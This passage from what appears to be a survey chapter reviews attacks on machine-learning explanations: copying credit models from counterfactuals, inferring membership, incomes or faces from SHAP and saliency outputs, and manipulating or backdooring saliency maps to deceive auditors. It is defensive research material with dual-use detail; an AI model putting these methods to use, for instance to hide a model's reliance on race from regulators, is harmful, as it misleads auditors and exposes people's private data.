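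*DualCF* points out that a copy trained with this method tends to misplace the lender's cut-off, a problem Wang and colleagues call decision boundary shift. Suppose the attacker varies only income, keeping debt at £10,000 and time in the job at two years. The lender refuses an applicant on £30,000 and gives a counterfactual of £45,000. A copy trained on those two examples will tend to put the cut-off halfway between them, at about £37,500, although the real one is at £45,000. Wang and colleagues correct this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking for its counterfactual, which will be an applicant on slightly less than £45,000. The copy then trains on two examples close to the cut-off, one on each side, so the halfway point is almost exactly right.

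For a linear model, one such pair is enough to work out the decision rule exactly. Suppose the lender's method looks for the nearest applicant but slightly overshoots the cut-off, stopping at 72 points for an approval and 68 for a refusal. The line between the two counterfactuals gives the relative weights, as the nearest counterfactual did earlier, and their midpoint scores 70, which locates the cut-off. The attacker never sees a score, so can't tell whether the real formula uses 2, −3 and 5 or 4, −6 and 10, but the decisions are the same either way. Wang and colleagues have no equivalent proof for nonlinear models.

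They tested the method on neural networks for two synthetic and three real datasets, averaging 100 runs for each number of queries. Counterfactuals gave better copies than predictions alone, and DualCF did best when there were few queries. The gaps narrowed as queries increased, because enough predictions can train a good copy on their own. The copies being compared all had the same architecture and training settings, so these results are better evidence of how much counterfactuals help than the comparison on Adult Income.

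### When the lender explains only refusals

DualCF works only if the service tells approved applicants what would get them refused, which few lenders have any reason to do. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) devised an attack that works against lenders that explain only their refusals. When training the copy on counterfactuals, the attack penalises it only for giving one an approval probability below 0.5, a method they call counterfactual clamping. The attack relies on counterfactuals lying near the target's decision boundary, where the approval probability is about 0.5. Real counterfactuals often overshoot that boundary, and forcing the copy to output exactly 0.5 at each of them worked poorly.

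After 400 queries, clamping reached 94% fidelity on Adult Income and 99% on a dataset of credit card defaults. Aïvodji and colleagues' method, which used the same kind of counterfactuals, reached 91% and 89%. These gains show the value of a better training method, but they don't show how much the counterfactuals themselves contribute.

Dissanayake and Dutta also worked out how fidelity should grow with the number of queries. The straight line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, even if the boundary is curved. The attacker therefore learns one point on the boundary from each nearest counterfactual, along with the direction the boundary faces there, and can lay a flat plane against it. If the approved region is convex (has no dents), the planes enclose it in a polytope, a many-sided solid that serves as the copy.

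With n random queries and d features, the expected error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)). Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features, but 32 times as many with 11, the number in the Adult Income dataset. The formula holds for many queries, a smooth boundary, exact nearest counterfactuals and test inputs spread evenly over the whole space. In simulations with spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the formula predicts.

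Most neural networks don't have a convex approved region, so Dissanayake and Dutta give a separate guarantee for ReLU networks. They divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. A single nearest counterfactual then reveals the boundary in its cell. If the boundary passes through k cells, and at least a fraction v of all inputs have their counterfactual in any given one of them, then

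probability of recovering the whole boundary ≥ 1 − k × (1 − v)ⁿ

A more convoluted boundary raises k and lowers v, and both changes increase the number of queries the attacker needs. A linear model is the simplest case, because one explained refusal reveals the whole rule. If the lender refuses 40% of possible applications, five random ones have a 92% chance of including a refusal. If the lender also explains approvals, the first query reveals the rule. Explaining only refusals therefore does little to protect a linear model, since an attacker can easily submit an application that is bound to fail.

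### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a counterfactual can reveal the exact threshold used in one of them. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 and debt under £12,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £8,000 is refused and told that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. Another, with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £15,000, is told that the debt must fall just below £12,000. These two explanations reveal both thresholds. With a larger tree, the attacker also has to check for other thresholds in parts of the input space they haven't queried.

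Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that does this systematically and exactly recovers decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. In many settings it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older method of extracting trees. Khouna and colleagues measured fidelity on ordinary test data and on inputs spread evenly over the whole space. The second test matters because a copy can match the original on all ordinary applicants and still lack a branch that none of them reaches. Otto and colleagues recovered linear classifiers exactly with a small number of targeted queries. Both results need precise counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues' attack requires counterfactuals that are at least locally optimal, and Otto and colleagues assume a service that follows its stated rule without error.

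### Blurring counterfactuals, and watching for thieves

That dependence on precision suggests a defence. Ezzeddine and colleagues added the calibrated randomness of differential privacy to a counterfactual generator. Oksuz and colleagues report that copies trained on these counterfactuals agreed with the target less often, with agreement falling towards that of copies trained without any. The counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness to applicants. But like XRand, this defence doesn't change the model's predictions, which an attacker can still use to copy it. Training the lender's model with differential privacy doesn't prevent this either, because it protects the people in the training data rather than the model.

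Choosing a different generator can have a similar effect without adding noise. Dissanayake and Dutta used 100 queries to attack a model trained on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. Clamping reached a fidelity of 95% when the service returned the nearest counterfactual, but 80% when it used C-CHVAE, a neural network that generates realistic applicants. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals often lay well inside the approved region, so they located the boundary less precisely. Realism alone doesn't explain the lower fidelity, since clamping also reached 95% when the service returned the most similar approved applicant. The drawback of C-CHVAE is that applicants who follow its counterfactuals may have to change more than necessary.

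Other defences, including monitoring systems such as PRADA, try to recognise an attacker by looking for unusual patterns in a customer's queries. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that these would catch their attack, because it needs few queries and none of them depends on the answer to an earlier one, which leaves no telltale sequence. On all three of their datasets, an attacker who knew the data distribution reached a fidelity of about 90% or more with 250 queries. The attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts under false names. However, they didn't test their argument by running a detector against the attack.

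*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes adding a digital watermark to counterfactuals so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. This avoids making explanations worse for everyone. Watermarks deter thieves who intend to sell access to the copy. Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarks do little against anyone who uses the copy in private, and an attacker who uses it to practise evading the original model has no reason to publish it.

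### Using attributions to choose the next query

LIME and SHAP scores show which features are worth changing, though they don't usually locate the decision boundary. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues, starts from a few sample records and requests an explanation for each. It then changes the highest-scoring features to create new queries, aiming for inputs on both sides of the boundary, and trains a copy of the model on the answers. The service has to reveal only a label and an explanation.

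The attack worked best on simple models of tabular data. For a logistic regression trained on breast cancer records, it produced a closely matching copy with 100 queries. Complex decision trees required more queries and a wider range of sample records, because an attacker who starts in one part of a tree may never reach the others. On images, explanations of individual pixels weren't informative enough to guide the search, because changing one pixel rarely reverses a decision the way changing an applicant's income can.

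It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the explanations. The natural comparison is an older attack that solves equations for the model's weights, but its designers didn't report a query count for the breast cancer data. A count of 100 requests can also understate how much an attack uses the target model, because a service may run the model hundreds of times to produce one LIME or SHAP explanation.

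Attackers can also train a copy to match the target's attributions as well as its predictions, much as Milli and colleagues did with gradients. Yan and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers on the target's heat maps and predictions, and compared them with copies trained on predictions alone, which Oksuz and colleagues single out as a clean comparison. The explanations added at most 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, but up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Explanations may add less on easy tasks because predictions alone are enough to copy the model. In a similar comparison, Ma and colleagues gained 11.59 points of fidelity on a model that classifies molecules represented as graphs, though the gain varied with the architecture and the explanation method.

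Turning off the explanations would remove only part of this advantage. In another study, Yan and colleagues let the attacker derive explanations from the target model's predictions, and these still provided some of the benefit.

Perturbing the explanations achieved even less in the one test that Oksuz and colleagues report. The attack, also by Yan and colleagues, generated its own images and trained the copy on explanations as well as predictions. Small deliberate distortions of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Distortions of that size may leave the broad pattern of a heat map intact, which may be enough to train the copy. The explanations may also have contributed little to begin with. If withholding them would lower the copy's accuracy by only one point, distorting them couldn't be expected to lower it by more, so a test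 of this defence needs a third condition in which the attacker receives no explanations.

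## Recovering personal data from explanations

Attackers can use explanations to recover personal data as well as to copy models. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, membership inference can reveal that someone was a patient. Model inversion can recover a salary or a photograph. Attribute inference, a partial form of inversion, recovers one hidden fact about a person, such as their race.

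Membership inference threatens people in the training data, whereas the other two attacks often threaten the person whose case the explanation describes, even if that person is new to the lender.

### How training leaves a trace in the gradient

Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so a small change to one of these records often affects the output less than the same change to a record outside the training data. The difference is greatest when the model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data.

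Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, looked for this difference in the input gradient. They measured how much its values vary across the features:

variance = (v₁ − v̄)² + … + (vₙ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the gradient for feature i and v̄ is the average gradient across features. The attacker guesses "member" if the variance is below a threshold. The attacker can set this threshold by training shadow models, which imitate the target but have training records the attacker knows. Half of the records in the tests were members, so a random guess was right 50% of the time.

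The attack beat guessing on Purchase, a dataset of shopping histories, and Texas, a dataset of hospital stays. The models trained on these datasets had both overfitted. The Purchase model had 100% accuracy on its training data and 75% on new data, and the Texas model had 98% and 52%. On Adult Income, where the model had 85% accuracy on both training and new data, the attack did no better than guessing. The image classifiers also overfitted badly, but the attack failed on them because gradient variance differed so much between images that a threshold couldn't separate those in the training data from those that weren't.

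The gradient did not help an attacker who could already calculate the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction was. That calculation requires the record's true label and the model's probabilities, so the information leaked by the gradient matters most when a service returns only a label and an explanation.

Membership inference attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues conjectured that such methods resist these attacks because they query the model on altered inputs unlike any real record, where its behaviour reflects little of what it learned. They considered this a flaw in the explanations as well as a protection. However, they tested LIME only on models trained on 1,000 records. On the Purchase dataset, even the gradient attack failed with a training set of that size.

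### Using the distance to the boundary

In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) did infer membership from LIME, using its linear model to estimate how far a record lies from the decision boundary. For the lender's applicant, who scored 40 against a cut-off of 70 with weights of 2, −3 and 5, the distance is 30 / √(2² + 3² + 5²), or about 4.9. This is also the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The attacker compares it with a threshold set using about 30 records whose membership they already know. Testing each person then takes one query.

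A counterfactual gives the distance directly. The table shows how often the attack was right, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. NICE builds its counterfactual from a real record with the opposite answer, Wachter's method uses optimisation, and Growing Spheres searches outwards from the original record.

| Dataset | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 85% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
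| Location | 71% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Texas | 64% | 63% | 76% | 82% |
| Adult Income | Near chance | 51% | 49% | 49% |

These results count against the conjecture that LIME is safe, but they are consistent with Shokri and colleagues' account of which models are at risk. When the Purchase model generalised better, the distances for members and non-members overlapped almost completely. Even a failed search for a counterfactual can reveal membership, because on Texas, Growing Spheres found one for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members. This was probably because members lay further from the boundary and the search had a limit.

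Average success can hide the most serious privacy risk, that an attacker identifies a few people with high confidence. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) therefore also reports the share of members an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. The paper's stronger attack uses shadow models to learn what counterfactual distances to expect for non-members, then flags records with unusual distances. On HELOC, the home-equity dataset, it caught 5.13% of members when the service used C-CHVAE. Its AUC was 0.679, so it ranked a random member above a random non-member about 68% of the time. On Adult Income and a dataset of diabetic patients, the attacks stayed close to chance.

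A flag is more likely to be right when members make up a larger share of the people the attacker checks. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so five out of six flags would be right. If there were 99,000 non-members instead, it would flag the same 51 members but 990 non-members, and only one flag in 20 would be right. The attack is therefore a greater danger to people on a short list of suspected patients than to the population of a town.

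The HELOC result also depended on knowing whether members or non-members were closer to their counterfactuals. With C-CHVAE, members were closer, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this is because generative networks like C-CHVAE tend to produce examples that resemble their training data. An attacker who didn't know about the reversal would have guessed wrong. Hamdache and colleagues' attacker learns which group is closer from the 30 known records.

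### How much the explanation adds

Oksuz and colleagues report that in a comparison by Ezzeddine and colleagues on a dataset of EEG recordings, adding counterfactuals raised a membership attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

The contribution of explanations is harder to isolate in the attack by Liu and colleagues, who used them to rank the regions of an image by importance. They then altered those regions and recorded how the model's confidence fell. On CIFAR-100, the attack achieved an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931, depending on the explanation method, and caught 2.2% to 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. As mentioned earlier, this attack beat older ones even without explanations, so they account for only part of these scores.

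Two broader comparisons suggest that a service can't avoid the problem by choosing another popular method. In DeepLeak, Benhmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks had. The explanations' sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the broad type of method did. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE on decision trees, random forests and neural networks. All of their membership inference and training-data extraction attacks were feasible. Feasibility is a weak standard, however, and the repeated failures on Adult Income show that success on one model provides little evidence about the risk to another.

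### Publishing a surrogate, or the records themselves

A firm might publish a simple surrogate of its model to show how it makes decisions. Naretto and colleagues found that such a surrogate can leak more than the original model about which records were in the training data. The leakage depended on how closely the surrogate imitated the original and how much it overfitted. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, also reports that membership inference succeeded more often on surrogates and interpretable models than on black-box models. The firm needs to test for this leakage before release because it can't recall a published surrogate.

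Some explanations disclose training records. Influence functions explain a prediction by listing the training records that affected it most. Shokri and colleagues tested this method mainly on logistic regression models. Random queries kept returning the same few records, so they designed queries on which the records already found would have little influence. On data with many features, this recovered almost the entire training set. Unusual records tend to influence a model more, which puts members of minorities at high risk of exposure. A counterfactual service that shows a rejected applicant the most similar approved applicant also discloses a real person's record.

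### Working back from a SHAP report

In the earlier SHAP table, each value was a weight times the applicant's distance from the average. Suppose another lender uses a linear score in which income, in thousands of pounds, has a weight of 0.01 and an average of 40. An applicant shares a report that leaves out their income but gives its SHAP value as 0.15. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can reverse the calculation:

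income = 40 + 0.15 / 0.01 = 55

The applicant earns £55,000. An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can find both by applying twice with different incomes. If an income of £60,000 gets a SHAP value of 0.20 and an income of £30,000 gets −0.10, then £30,000 of extra income raises the SHAP value by 0.30. The weight is therefore 0.01 per £1,000. Dividing 0.20 by 0.01 shows that £60,000 is £20,000 above the average, so the average is £40,000.

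Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can use exact Shapley values to recover the inputs to a linear regression without error. Commercial services usually return approximations, and the effect of an error depends on the feature's weight in the model. If income is measured in thousands of pounds, an error of 0.02 in its Shapley value changes the inferred income by £2,000 when the weight is 0.01, but by £20,000 when it is 0.001. An attacker can therefore recover the features that most affect the model's output more accurately than those that barely affect it.

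Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, found the same pattern in nonlinear models when they attacked explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. These tools compare each person with a reference record, which replaces the average in the calculation above. One attacker, who had data similar to the victim's, requested explanations for 100 records and trained a small neural network to work out the inputs from the Shapley values. Its estimates were off by an average of 10% of each feature's range, which would be £10,000 for incomes between zero and £100,000.

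A second attacker had no such data and submitted random inputs instead. For each feature, the attacker looked for inputs whose Shapley values were close to the victim's. If those inputs had similar enough values for the feature, the attacker used them to estimate the victim's value, and otherwise made no estimate. This recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and models that combine many decision trees were less so. On a credit card dataset, the first attacker's error was about 6% for the feature most strongly correlated with the model's output and 28% for one of the most weakly correlated.

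Query limits offer little protection here, since raising the number of queries from 100 to 1,600 reduced the errors only slightly. But the attacker needs the victim's report, which the victim might post online or the company might send to an outside analyst. Some explanation tools print the person's data beside the Shapley values, so anyone with the report can read the data directly.

### Rebuilding a face from a saliency map

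Saliency maps can expose the people in photographs because they preserve the layout of the image. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues considered a model that predicts emotions from faces, which might be used to monitor classroom engagement. The attacker obtains the model's prediction and saliency map for a photograph of someone and tries to rebuild the face with a neural network. The attacker trains this network on photographs they already have, using the target model's output for each one.

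Zhao and colleagues measured success by checking whether a separate face-recognition model could identify the person in the rebuilt image. Adding a saliency map raised the identification rate by up to 33 times compared with the prediction alone. The ratio is this large partly because an emotion prediction reveals little about identity. When the target model's task was to identify celebrities, explanations raised the rate by up to 2.4 times.

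Among single maps, those made by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value leaked the most, because this method leaves traces of the photograph in the map. Grad-CAM leaked less, and plain gradients leaked even less. Services that returned a separate Grad-CAM map for each possible answer gave the attacker more information. Someone who wants to dispute a prediction may also want those maps, because they show why the model didn't choose another answer.

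Withholding the maps didn't stop the attack entirely. The attacker could train a surrogate that produces saliency maps, learn to predict those maps from the target's predictions, and use the predicted maps to rebuild the face. This raised the identification rate by up to 2.15 times. The experiments favoured the attacker because the attacker's photographs came from the same collections as the victims'. Training on different data weakened the attack, but it still did better than an attack using predictions alone.

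### Inferring an attribute that the model never received

A lender might remove race and sex from its data to protect applicants' privacy. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal these attributes anyway. Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to predict race or sex from a model's explanations, using records for which the attacker already knew the attribute. They tested four feature attribution methods on four datasets, which covered income, criminal defendants, law students and credit.

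| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute included in the model's data | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Attribute removed from training data and inputs | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The figures are average F1 scores, which combine the share of positive guesses that are right with the share of actual positives found. An F1 score can be high just because one group is much larger than the other. If two-thirds of the people in a dataset are men, an attacker who always guesses "man" gets an F1 score of 0.80. The more useful finding is that the attack did better with explanations than earlier attacks did with predictions. Adding predictions to the explanations didn't improve the attack.

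Because race and sex had very low correlations with the other attributes, Duddu and Boutet argue that the attack exploits information the model has memorised. But several attributes can predict race together even if none does so alone. And a model that never received anyone's race can't have memorised it, so the information must come from the remaining inputs, such as a postcode. An explanation calculated from those inputs can't contain more information about an applicant's race than the inputs do, so the privacy loss is clearest when the attacker has the explanation but not the application form.

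### What differential privacy covers

Differential privacy is the strongest general defence against membership inference. Applied during training, it limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Patel and colleagues point out that an explanation calculated only from the finished model has the same protection. If the explanation method also uses private records, such as the background data for SHAP, those records need separate protection.

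Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a limit on membership inference when the whole process that produces a counterfactual is differentially private:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates on members and non-members. Its limit is about 55% when ε is 0.1 and 82% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the limit exceeds 99% and guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks may be much less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it could also move the decision boundary, so that refused applicants would have to change more to be accepted.

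Training a model with differential privacy does not protect a new applicant whose SHAP report reveals their income, because their record was never in the training data. Luo and colleagues considered applying differential privacy to the explained record instead, but any two applicants would then have to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations, which would tell them little about their own cases.

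Other ways to reduce overfitting have the same limitation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, usually makes membership inference harder. But in Luo and colleagues' experiments it generally helped the attacker recover inputs, because it made the model smoother and its explanations easier to reverse.

### Protecting the explanation and the report

A service can also alter each explanation before releasing it. In DeepLeak, limiting extreme values, hiding some values and adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Those results concern membership, so they don't show whether the same changes would prevent someone from working out a salary.

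Luo and colleagues found that rounding Shapley values did little to stop the attacker who had similar data. They restricted each value to 5, 10 or 20 levels, but the combination of values still identified the record. With 14 features and five levels, there are about six billion possible combinations. Rounding did hinder the attacker without data, who worked on one feature at a time. If the lender in the SHAP example rounded to one decimal place, a reported 0.2 would only narrow the income to between £55,000 and £65,000.

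Releasing only the most important Shapley values limits how many features an attacker can recover, but doesn't protect the features those values describe. When Luo and colleagues released only the top fifth of the values for the Adult Income dataset, the average error on the recovered features fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.2% of their range.

A defence that alters only a model's predictions can still let its explanations leak information. MemGuard adds noise to the model's confidence scores to disrupt membership attacks. Liu and colleagues' attacks still had AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 against it, because the explanations still showed which regions of the image mattered. XRand has the opposite weakness because it alters only the explanations. A service that releases both predictions and explanations therefore has to test them together.

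Because an explanation can reveal the data behind it, Oksuz and colleagues recommend protecting stored explanations like other sensitive personal data. That means restricting who can read them, encrypting them, recording access and deleting them when no longer needed. Luo and colleagues argue that people should have a right to get their explanations forgotten. A lender can delete its own copies, but not one that an applicant has posted online to ask why they were refused. A warning on the explanation that its scores may reveal an applicant's income would at least let applicants decide what to share.

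## Changing a saliency map without changing the prediction

The attackers described so far wanted accurate explanations, but others want misleading ones. A lender, for example, might want to hide from a regulator that its model relies on race. Such attackers usually leave the prediction unchanged, because a different decision or a drop in accuracy would attract attention.

Their options depend on what they control. Anyone who submits an image can alter it before the model receives it. A developer can alter the model's weights, or plant a trigger that makes the explanation misleading only on chosen inputs. All three attacks work on saliency maps and other explanations built from gradients. (LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, and attackers fool them in other ways.)

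### Altering the image

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes the earliest attack on explanations that Baniecki and Biecek found. The attacker looks for a change to an image that is too small to notice and alters the saliency map as much as possible without changing the label. At each step, they calculate which pixel changes would alter the map most and make them, keeping every pixel close to its original value. After 300 steps, they keep the image whose map changed most among those that still get the original label.

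The attack worked on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In one example, it moved the map for a picture of a lorry to a cloud above the lorry. Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to change, but the attack altered them too. Influence functions were also vulnerable, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

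Some of this instability doesn't require an attacker. At one strength, random noise left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. However, the overall shape of the map stayed much the same, so a person would notice less change than that figure suggests.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. The attacker adjusts the image to make this quantity small:

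‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ × ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, h gives the map, t is the map the attacker wants, and g gives the network's outputs. The number γ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping the outputs the same. Dombrowski and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map for a photograph of a cat, and made another map spell out a message that it had been manipulated. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted label never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

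### Why a tiny change can redirect the gradient

If a network returns the larger of its two inputs, f = max(x₁, x₂), then at (1.00, 0.99) its output is 1.00 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map assigns all the importance to x₁. Changing each input by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which moves all the importance to x₂.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the general case in terms of curvature. The inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant while the gradient turns with the surface. For a smooth network,

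change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface

The surface of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, as in the example above. Curvature has no limit at a corner, so the bound gives no protection there. A linear model such as the lender's formula has no curvature, so altering an application doesn't change its gradient.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that large inputs make the attack easier because many small changes add up. Suppose a unit gives equal weight to each of D inputs, and its weight vector has length 1. Moving every input by ε in the most effective direction changes the unit's total by ε√D, which is 1.7ε for three inputs but 387ε for a colour photograph made of 150,000 numbers. In a very simple network, the same change would also alter the prediction. In deeper networks, the directions that affect the map and the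 prediction can differ, so an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't think this shows that saliency methods are broken. Each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at that image, and the two maps differ because the sensitivity differs. But a radiologist who reads the map as "the model found the tumour here" is misled, because that reading assumes that nearly identical scans get nearly identical maps.

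Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) emphasise in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that whether an altered map deceives anyone also depends on the reader. A map that highlights a cloud would puzzle anyone who can see the lorry, but a false map of a medical scan may be harder to dismiss. Baniecki and Biecek describe a test by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 people used explanations to judge whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. Manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

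### Altering the model

An attack that alters the image has to be repeated for each new image, but changing the network's weights can alter the maps for all of them. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019), the attacker fine-tunes a trained network to keep its predictions accurate while penalising any map that differs from the desired one. One version makes the map highlight the edge of every image, wherever the object is. The table gives results for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, with a separate manipulated model in each row.

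| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Test images with a fooled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Heo and colleagues chose the threshold for counting a map as fooled, so the last column depends partly on that choice. In a more ambitious attack, they tried to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures that contained both. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's score backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The swap succeeded about 95% of the time on VGG19 but never on DenseNet121.

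They also manipulated a model trained on the Adult Income census dataset. Before the extra training, LRP assigned high importance to race and sex. Afterward, it assigned them almost none, while the model's accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator who received only the manipulated model would have no earlier explanation for comparison.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what the model relied on, which could make the new maps accurate. Using DenseNet121, they removed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they followed the original map's order, the predictions of the original and manipulated models deteriorated almost identically. Following the manipulated map's order did less damage than removing parts at random. This is good evidence that the new map was a poor guide to what the model relied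 on, although images with missing parts are unlike the ones it was trained on.

Adding small amounts of noise to the weights didn't expose the manipulation. Comparing several explanation methods might have exposed it, because fooling Grad-CAM in this way changed only 0.4% to 5.8% of the LRP maps, depending on the network.

### Planting a trigger

A manipulated model can also give normal explanations until it receives an input with a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained image classifiers in which the trigger changed the explanation, the prediction or both.

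The "full disguise" attack changes the prediction but keeps the saliency map the original model would have given. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changed at least 99.8% of the predictions to "automobile". Accuracy on ordinary images was between 90.9% and 91.9%, compared with 91.9% before the attack. An analyst would see a picture of a dog labelled "automobile", with a map that highlighted the dog's head but not the trigger.

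Falsified saliency maps can defeat defences that use explanations to find triggers. One such defence, SentiNet, uses Grad-CAM to cut out the most important region of an image, then pastes it onto other images to see whether their labels change. In Noppel and colleagues' test, a classifier using SentiNet's measurements recognised ordinary back doors with at least 97% accuracy. For fully disguised back doors, its accuracy was at most 66.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

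An analyst would become suspicious if a malware detector labelled a file "harmless" but listed features that made it look malicious. Noppel and colleagues therefore trained an Android malware detector to give both the wrong label and an explanation that made the app look harmless whenever malware contained a trigger. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The detector labelled all the malware with the trigger harmless, and nearly all of the ten most important features in its explanations were common in harmless apps. Its F1 score on apps without the trigger fell only from 0.679 to 0.672.

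These attacks require the attacker to control the training. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes "composite" attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the prediction, then makes small changes to each input to disguise the explanation.

### Two models that agree on all the data

The experiments show that particular models can be manipulated, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that the problem is general. The proof relies on the data manifold, the region of input space where real inputs lie. For example, most ways of setting the 784 pixels in a small image produce static, and handwritten digits fill only a thin region of the input space. Training determines how a model behaves within that region but barely constrains how the output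 changes as an input leaves it. The gradient also includes the directions that lead out of the region.

Let D be the number of input values and d the number of independent directions in which real data vary. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, Anders and colleagues prove that another classifier exists that gives exactly the same output everywhere on the manifold, but whose map is almost the target:

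average squared difference from the target map ≤ d / D

The proof keeps the gradient unchanged in the d directions along the manifold and sets it freely in the other D − d. No test on real data could distinguish the two classifiers. The maps are scaled so that they can differ by at most 1 at any input. If 20 directions were enough to describe handwritten digits, the bound d/D would be 20/784, or about 0.026.

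The smallest case has two inputs. Suppose a lender's records give men s = 1 and women s = 0. The other input, p, is 1 for members of a certain club and 0 for everyone else. Every man in the data belongs to the club, and no woman does. The lender approves anyone for whom the model returns 1, so the model f = s approves men and refuses women. Since p − s is zero for everyone in the data, the lender can add it to the model without changing any of their decisions. The model is then f = s + (p − s) = p.

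| Applicant | s | p | Output of f = s | Output of f = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the club | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman outside the club | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man outside the club (not in the data) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman in the club (not in the data) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient on s is 1 for the original model and 0 for the new one. An auditor who sees only the gradients would conclude that the lender has stopped using applicants' sex, even though the new model still approves every man and refuses every woman.

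Anders and colleagues give a similar example in which a bank's model has a weight of 0.9 on sex and 0.1 on income. The bank adds tax paid as an input, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds a term to the score, 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax), that is always zero. The weights become 0.9 on sex, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, so the score appears to depend almost entirely on money. The weight on sex hasn't changed, and the contributions of income and tax nearly cancel. An auditor who added those two contributions together would notice this, but one who read a ranked list of features might not.

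Anders and colleagues also manipulated image classifiers, by training them to match the original outputs while producing a chosen map. The resulting maps resembled the number 42, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated model produced misleading maps under the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients, so agreement among these methods is weak evidence that a map shows what the model relies on.

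### Is the new explanation false?

A gradient of 0 on s correctly describes the formula f = p, because changing s while keeping p fixed would have no effect. But it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the model treats men and women alike, since the demographic parity gap is 1.00 for both models.

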